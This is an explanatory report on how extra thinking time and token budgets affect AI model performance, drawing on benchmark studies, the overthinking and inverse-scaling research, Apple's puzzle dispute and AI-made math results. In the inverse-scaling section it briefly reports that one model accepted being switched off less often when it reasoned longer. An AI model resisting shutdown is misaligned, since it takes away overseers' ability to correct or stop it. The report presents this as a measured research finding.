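METR didn't design its tests to measure how much thinking time equals a better-trained model. METR told Ord that it runs each agent until its performance levels off, without trying to keep the cost down, so it can spend many times what the result required. Some of its later evidence suggests that a larger token budget alone achieves little, since quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code barely changed the model's time horizon.

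METR has also proposed a measure that includes cost, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people below that budget and less above it. Agents did poorly in early results on the NanoGPT speedrun, but newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 could do better.

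## Does a larger budget let a model solve tasks it could not solve before?

A larger budget sometimes lets a model solve tasks it could not solve before, usually because a smaller budget cut the agent off before it could finish. Once each attempt is long enough to finish the task, ten attempts tend to solve about as many tasks as one attempt ten times as long. Newer models gain less from starting over, and on some very hard problems they do better with one long attempt.

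The most direct evidence comes from the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. With earlier results on two security benchmarks included, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

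All six models in the main experiment ran in the same ReAct scaffold, which compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the scaffold ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model made five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the second, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

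A run counted as a success from the moment the model first submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The resulting curve gives the share of runs with a correct submission within a given number of tokens. The curve can only rise, so it can't show any harm from longer thinking, and this scoring assumes that someone can pick the right answer out of several. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

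The scores for small budgets came from the early parts of these long runs rather than from separate short ones. METR (2026) points out that the two methods can give different scores, because an agent that expects to work for a day may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a week.

### What the extra tokens added

The table gives the average gain from the largest budget that other evaluations usually allow to the largest budget in the study.

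| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long programming tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
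| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved. The variation between models was also almost as large as the average gain.

The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The first few million tokens therefore matter a great deal in software, while the next few million add little.

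Models also left much of their budget unused. When the scaffold didn't tell them whether they were right, 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. This happened even though the scaffold invited the model after each submission to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs used up all their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold, and a different one might have gotten more out of the same budgets.

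A curve counts as having leveled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and most of the curves on the security benchmarks were still rising. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off earlier, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, every model leveled off within 16,000 tokens.

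The bar for counting a curve as still rising was low. Each Terminal-Bench curve summarizes 430 runs, so two extra successes in the last doubling of the budget were enough.

### One long run or ten short ones?

A higher score at a larger budget doesn't establish claim (c), that more thinking solves tasks the model never solved before, because repeated shorter attempts might do as well. McFadyen and colleagues therefore compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. The ten runs counted as solving a task if any one of them solved it.

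| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

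Ten FrontierMath runs of 1 million tokens each did slightly better than one run of 10 million tokens, so on average, retries alone could account for the 11.7 points models gained when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

With smaller totals, one long run does better than several short ones on the three benchmarks where the model works with tools. For example, one FrontierMath run of 5 million tokens does better than ten runs of 500,000. An agent that has to explore a problem, write code and test it may need more than 500,000 tokens to finish, and restarting throws away its progress. This supports a modest form of (c), in which the larger budget gives the model room to do work it already knows how to do.

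On the two benchmarks without tools, separate attempts come out ahead at small budgets because one attempt takes few tokens. The HealthBench gain is probably too high, because the language model that graded the replies made large errors, and the best of ten noisy grades is likely to be one that was too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the grades were too high about as often as too low, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, stronger models rechecked the grading and found that only one of 2,186 wrong answers had been accepted, so the gain there is real.

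On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten runs of a million tokens than with one run of 10 million. The same was true of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. This is the study's best evidence for a stronger form of (c), because a million tokens allows a serious attempt, and the longer run still solved problems that ten such attempts missed. But with 12 problems, the difference may be only one or two problems, and ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% per run.

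The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, and it took only the security tests. Restarts also had diminishing returns in later experiments. When Wang and colleagues ran about 100 separate Qwen agents on each task, the first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the full group's improvement.

Letting agents build on each other's work had a much larger effect on some tasks. When the task was to turn a proof into a form a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100. The best of ten teams of ten, whose members posted notes in a shared forum, scored 54.8 in the same amount of time. A single agent averaged only 3.5, so restarts had no realistic chance of reaching that score. More sharing isn't always better, though, since one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

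On short programming problems, several quick attempts without reasoning work about as well as one attempt with reasoning. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts of the first kind to one of the second, using the same model. The results differed by at most 1.3 points on each of the three benchmarks, and neither method was consistently better.

### Feedback during the run

Longer runs help partly because models can submit more than once. From the first submission to the last, success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain on FrontierMath came within three submissions, while models kept improving on Humanity's Last Exam through 12 or 13 submissions.

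Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The effect on success wasn't statistically significant on the other three benchmarks, though on Terminal-Bench, models with feedback needed five submissions instead of 14 to get most of the gain.

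The result on Humanity's Last Exam would be hard to reproduce in practice. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't try every option, but it could still rule out plausible answers one by one. Doing that requires a reliable way to check each answer, which a programmer with good tests may have.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) isolates the value of such feedback by comparing three ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same token budget on 15 hard programming tasks: reasoning without feedback, making separate attempts and keeping the best, and working in a loop that returned feedback on its code.

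| Budget | Reasoning alone | Best of separate attempts | Loop with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 60% | 80% | 58% |
| 5,000 tokens | 73% | 78% | 93% |

With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved nearly every task, while reasoning alone and separate attempts both leveled off well below 100%. This suggests that longer reasoning without testing is a poor use of tokens for a model that can test its work. With 1,000 tokens, the loop did worst, presumably because the model had too few tokens left to act on what it learned. The sample is only 15 tasks, but the gap at the larger budget is wide.

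### What improves from one model to the next

McFadyen and colleagues separately estimated how much newer models improved in reach, reliability and efficiency. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Chance that a task is within reach | Success rate on tasks within reach | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
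| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the gains in reach were larger on harder tasks. Newer models might seem less efficient than they are because they solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, the savings were similar. (FrontierMath had too few such tasks for this check.)

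The table does not fully separate reach from reliability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 26% chance of getting the required two successes in ten runs, while one that succeeds half the time has a 99% chance. Some of the apparent growth in reach may therefore be better reliability on tasks that the older model could already solve sometimes.

Progress is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

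### Can an older model catch up with more tokens?

METR's note on measuring ability describes what the answer depends on. Let s(x) be a model's score when it spends x. If a new model only needs less spending for every result, then

s_new(x) = s_old(c × x)

for some constant c, and the old model can always match it by spending c times as much. If c is 10, for example, an old model with 10 million tokens equals a new one with 1 million. But if the new model's curve levels off at a higher score, no amount of spending will be enough. METR sees some reason to believe that new models often make scores available that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

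On most benchmarks, the AISI results fit METR's view. Every curve starts near zero, so an older model with a large budget will beat a newer one that stops early enough. But with the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six models on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and in 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. In those pairs, the older model never matched the newer one's best score within the tested range. More tokens would probably not have helped Opus 4 or GPT-5 on FrontierMath, since their curves had already leveled off.

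On HealthBench, the newer model scored higher in only eight of the 15 pairs, and small budgets were enough for all six models, so an older model could replace a newer one without extra thinking. The result is similar for most SWE-Bench Pro tasks, since the benchmark had 71 tasks out of 100 that every model could solve. FrontierMath had only four such problems out of 12.

AISI's security tasks provide one example of a weaker model partly catching up with stronger ones by using more tokens. AISI estimated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models at the current frontier, the same increase in tokens raised it from about 2 hours to about 14. The weaker model with 50 million tokens therefore outperformed the strongest models with 2.5 million, but it was much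 further behind them when both had 50 million than when both had 2.5 million.

Results for OpenAI's later models are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra the same score on its general index, but Astra used fewer tokens, as would be expected if it were only more efficient. On the coding index, Sol used three times as many tokens as Astra and still scored 2 points lower. In OpenAI's computer-use tests, Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes.

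Each of these results was measured at only one budget, so Sol might have done better with even more time. For this reason, OpenAI's Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators should publish performance across a range of compute budgets instead of a single number.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheaper models up to four times the token allowance of a single attempt and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five overall.

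| Kind of task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with a larger budget | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| Competitive programming | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Work in everyday apps | 49% | 51% | 93% |
| Command-line tasks | 10% | 10% | 43% |

In mathematics, extra attempts closed about half of the gap between Flash and Opus, but Flash then cost 18 cents per problem, compared with 10 cents for Opus. In programming, Flash needed no extra attempts, and two attempts raised the weaker GPT-OSS-120B from 91% to 97%, above Opus.

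The larger budgets barely improved Flash's results on the agent tasks. Two other models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next, failed all 30 command-line tasks at every budget. But Yang and colleagues tested agent tasks less thoroughly. Because an agent's actions change its environment, they used the extra tokens to compare plans before a single run or review the work during it, rather than to make several complete runs. Their fourfold budget increase is also small compared with the tenfold and larger increases that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

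*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out analog chips, reports a similar gap between models. GLM-5.3 averaged about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra (34.5 million versus 11.2 million) but scored lower (0.48 versus 0.75).

### Budgets for the longest tasks

On long projects, even 10 million tokens can be too few. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 security tasks. The number of tokens in that run rose with the time a person would need:

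tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

If a is 1, a task that takes a person 40 hours needs 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and a benchmark score can keep rising as each budget increase lets the model finish somewhat longer tasks. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise much faster than AISI's fitted curve, so the figure for a week is doubtful. Individual tasks also varied a lot around the trend.

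According to Epoch AI, MirrorCode, the benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, has a similarly large budget on its current leaderboard, with 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt and three attempts at each task. The agent can run some of the tests as it works, so it gets the kind of feedback that makes long runs productive.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program in a 14-hour run, one of the benchmark's best-known successes, but the result fell just short of a complete solution. The best AI versions of that program passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect but doesn't count as solved. The original programs' code may also have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI doesn't think memorization explains the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did seem to have memorized.

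AISI cites MirrorCode as a case where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. The METR researcher joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that METR doesn't know the limits of adding tokens. Adding tokens seems well suited to large software projects that divide into parts, and to machine-learning experiments that reward trying many options that each need little compute.

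## When does longer thinking fail to help, or do harm?

Longer thinking fails to help when a model lacks something that more text can't supply, such as an accurate view of an image or a reliable way to check its answer. It does harm when the extra text leads the model away from a correct answer or toward irrelevant details. Adding computation evenly to every step can also lower an agent's success rate.

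### Abandoning right answers

A model that keeps thinking after it has found the right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking, though they also use the word for extra thinking that is merely wasteful.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. They used budget forcing (adding "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop) to vary the thinking of two open 32-billion-parameter models from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, they report that the accuracy of a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On another set of mathematics problems, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

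The slowing gains are plausible, but the final decline is weak evidence. The paper describes a single deterministic answer to each of the 60 problems at each budget, so each problem is worth 1.7 points. A score of 55.8% is therefore impossible, and a drop of 0.9 points would be about half a problem. The paper's count of right answers that later turned wrong is also inconsistent. It covers all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but it grows from 31 to 83.

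Other studies measure overthinking by cutting reasoning traces short, as *LLM Complexity* did. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares ordinary reasoning with an ideal rule that stops each attempt at the first point where the model would answer correctly. Accuracy rose with more compute but stayed below what the ideal rule would achieve, so some attempts reached the right answer and then lost it, even though longer thinking helped overall. Applying the ideal rule requires knowing the answer, and the rule also counts answers that were right by luck. The gap between the two accuracies is therefore an upper limit on what better stopping could gain.

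*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) takes several answers at each cut and defines the loss from overthinking as

P(k*) − P(n),

where P is the share of correct answers, k* is the cut with the highest share and n is the end of the trace. Random variation will tend to make this positive even if thinking longer does no harm, because k* is whichever cut happened to score best. A small loss measured this way is therefore not much evidence of overthinking.

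Comparing long answers with short ones is even less informative, because harder problems tend to produce longer answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily with length over 960 attempts at AIME problems by Nemotron-4B, a small model. It also reports that wrong attempts contained more unproductive second-guessing than right attempts of similar length, which is better evidence that some of the extra thinking was useless.

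### Distraction and false patterns

Longer thinking also gives a model more chances to work irrelevant details into its answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Inverse scaling means performance falls as a model uses more computation.

One test question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant statements about probability included as distractions. With little or no reasoning, the models almost always answered two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the distractions were snippets of code instead, Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 did better with more reasoning.

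Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length by setting a thinking budget and, separately, by collecting five answers to each question without a budget and ranking them by length. The ranking compares answers to the same question, but an answer may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong. DeepSeek-R1's largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, appeared only in the ranked answers. Opus 4's accuracy also fell as the set budget grew, which is better evidence that the length itself did harm.

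Familiar wording can cause the same problem. One question described the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models recognized the paradox and applied its complicated solution. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

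In the false-pattern task, models used real data to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the most useful clue, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely fixed the problem, because it could base its prediction on the most similar students.

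Longer reasoning can also change the attitudes a model expresses. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it less often with more thinking (47% of answers, down from 60%), while o3 accepted it more often (76%, up from 72%). Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their tasks to find failures, so their results don't indicate how common the problem is. *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) used four other benchmarks to repeat the comparison of five answers ranked by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With misleading distractors added, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. Those models all predate the main releases of 2026.

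### When the model misreads an image

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released since July 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones. A family counts towards the main score only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, so all 16 answers must be right. A model that gets 99% of answers right would score about 85% if its errors were independent.

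| Model | Thinking tokens, low effort | Thinking tokens, highest effort | Score, low effort | Score, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 204 | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 | 9,852 | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 | 6,616 | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 6,340 | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 | 5,162 | 61.1% | 63.0% |

Most models scored higher with more thinking, and none of the 15 highest-ranked did worse by more than chance variation. So inverse scaling, where longer thinking lowers accuracy, doesn't seem to be a general problem for the newest models on simple questions. In 8% of their wrong answers, though, they still answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. The Google models that gained nothing from high effort already used hundreds of tokens at low effort, which suggests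 that a little thinking provides most of the benefit.

The benefit also varied widely by type of task. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, its score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, although the model used more than 200 times as many thinking tokens over the whole test. Visual errors made up about 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects.

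Kelly and colleagues argue that these models rarely lack the ability, since they solved something in nearly every family of questions. But a single right answer to any of a family's four questions is enough to count. About half the shortfall in the main score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, so many failures were more than occasional slips. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores don't represent everyday use.

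One reason thinking helps so little with images is that models tend to rely on what they have already written. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning and gave it the correct information either in an image or in a written description. On one set of questions, nine of ten models corrected the error significantly more often with the text than with the image, with an average difference of 35.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B corrected it 95% of the time with the text and 40% of the time with the image. If a model misreads a picture at the start, further reasoning may therefore build on the mistake.

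In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), an agent that could re-inspect the image misidentified objects or people 19% less often, and misjudged sizes and distances 23% less often, than the same models without this ability. But it was no better at telling whether objects that overlap in a picture are actually lined up in space, perhaps because a second look at a flat image adds no information about depth.

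### Weak checking

Extra attempts help only if something can recognize the right answer. In a 2025 Microsoft Research comparison of nine models on eight benchmarks, Balachandran and colleagues found that the gains from longer thinking varied with the subject and complexity of the task. They concluded that checking and feedback had untapped potential to make models more accurate and reliable. Gains remain uneven in 2026 models, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on mathematics and vision show.

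A model that uses more thinking tokens than another also doesn't necessarily score higher. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 thinking tokens and scored 68.9%, while Gemini 4 Carbon averaged about half as many and scored 80.5%.

With a flawed check, more attempts can be worse than none. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculates how many programs a model should write when its tests sometimes accept wrong ones. If accepting a wrong program costs ten times what a right one is worth, the best number for almost every model was zero. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a program that passes is right with probability p, using it pays off only if

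p − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 91%. More attempts don't raise p, and they can lower it if the tasks that take many attempts are also the ones where wrong programs outnumber right ones.

Thinking time can help more when the model spends it on checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged whether each step in a solution to a hard mathematics problem was correct. On a combined measure of accuracy, gpt-oss-120b scored 61 at low effort and 75 at high effort. Sampling several quick verdicts didn't bring a substantial gain, which fits the earlier point that a majority vote can't correct a mistake most of the verdicts share.

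### Spending extra thought evenly in agents

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and most of them are easy. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent extra computation at every step of a task on a website. Before each action, gpt-oss-120b proposed several candidates, and the agent took the one proposed most often. In another version, an arbiter (a further call to the same model) compared the candidates and chose one.

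| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| Arbiter at uncertain steps only | 47.9% | 405,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

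On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, voting among 20 candidates used about 21 times as many tokens as taking the first one and succeeded less often. Lee and colleagues suspect that the votes split among differently worded versions of the same action.

The arbiter did better on this benchmark but sometimes overruled a choice that nearly all the candidates agreed on. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened, compared with 46.9% of the rest. The best-performing version called the arbiter only when the candidates disagreed. Their disagreement shows which decisions are uncertain, so the agent can decide when to call the arbiter without knowing the right answer.

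The figures in the last row are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose the cutoff for "uncertain" on the same tasks they used for scoring. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, success on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still higher than with an even spread. But a single candidate per step used the fewest tokens, less than a quarter as many as the other options.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) examines models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own hardware. The agents worked from screenshots on 361 ordinary computer tasks. Showing them one earlier screenshot raised average success from about 18% to over 25%, because without it they often repeated the same click. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 barely helped most models. In the model studied most closely, fewer runs hit the higher limit, but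 more ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task finished.

More steps therefore do little for an agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded. Stronger models may use extra steps better, since the leading models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on command-line work were still improving at 10 million tokens.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models face a limit that more thinking doesn't overcome. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a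 river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles of different sizes to compare reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. The models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero.

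Two further results suggested that a shortage of tokens didn't fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size where a model failed, its reasoning got shorter, although it had plenty of its token budget left. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi also didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection is clearly right, since the Apple team scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, even though those puzzles have no solution. But this can't explain all the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

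Lawsen also argued that the models ran into limits on output length. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution would fit within 64,000 tokens, and most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen has since proposed that models cut their answers short because they expect the full answer to be too long, and one model did write that it was stopping for this reason.

Compounding errors may explain more. An eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's rate, and a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete it only about 8% of the time. A model can therefore have the right method and still fail when it has to carry out every step itself.

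Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models could have remembered it. Still, an agent with tools would solve the puzzle this way, and the original experiment did not allow it.

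Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether output length explained the failures, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs weren't the whole problem. As in Apple's experiment, its reasoning per request grew with difficulty, then shrank once the puzzle was too hard. Results were worse when two copies worked together, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

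When the researchers tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini solved some with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

These models did collapse when they had to write out the moves of a long Tower of Hanoi solution without tools, but that doesn't establish a fixed limit on reasoning. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could do far more additions in a single turn than R1, so the length at which exact work breaks down can differ greatly between models. Addition is a different task, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also dates from 2025, so neither result settles how 2026 models would do on Apple's puzzles. The shrinking effort matters in practice because raising a token limit does nothing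 for a model that stops well before it. McFadyen and colleagues found the same when models left much of their budget unused.

### Work without a right answer

Writing, forecasting and choosing a research direction have no test to pass, so to measure how thinking time affects them, researchers would need to give the same model the same assignment at several effort levels and have judges who don't know the levels compare the results. The judges would have to avoid favoring answers just for being longer or more polished.

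The medical conversations in HealthBench are fairly similar to writing a long report or a research plan, and extra tokens soon stopped helping in those conversations. But medical replies are short, and longer documents might benefit from more planning and revision.

The grade-prediction task is a useful but limited comparison for forecasting. The researchers knew the grades, but a model couldn't check its prediction while thinking, just as a forecaster can't check the future. With no examples, more thinking made predictions worse for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini and better for Qwen3-32B, while several other models showed no clear trend. Examples lowered the error for every model. On this evidence, a forecaster would gain more from giving the model records of similar past cases than from giving it more time. But these were 2025 models predicting one kind of outcome, and real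 forecasting often involves searching for new information, which may be worth the extra time.

Evidence on research direction is thinner. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is evidence about the models' judgment but doesn't show whether more thinking would have improved the designs. In *Hard2Verify*, longer thinking made models better at finding faults in mathematical arguments. Judging a plan also involves finding faults, so this is a reason to expect some improvement. However, a mathematician can mark each step of a proof right or wrong, which nobody can do for a research plan.

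## What do AI-made proofs, algorithms and chip designs show about long thinking?

In 2026, AI models solved famous mathematical problems that no person or earlier model had solved. These results are the strongest possible evidence for claim (c), that more thinking solves tasks a model never solved before. But they mostly came from new models, and the published figures suggest that the better model usually mattered more than how long it thought. The clearest evidence that a huge amount of thinking helps is the Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents worked on together.

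### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

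*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and that special cases were solved in another 27%. The full solutions number about 235, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. At release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

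One result with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems like coloring a network of cities, where each city gets one of several colors. Every road has a rule that pairs the colors one to one, so the color at one end determines the color at the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, it's easy to find by picking a color for one city, following the roads to color the rest, and starting again with another color if that leads to a contradiction.

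The conjecture is that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where a coloring can obey almost all the rules, but not every one, from networks where every coloring breaks nearly all of them. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for many others that experts believe have none. The standard fast method for splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. One consequence of the proof is that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

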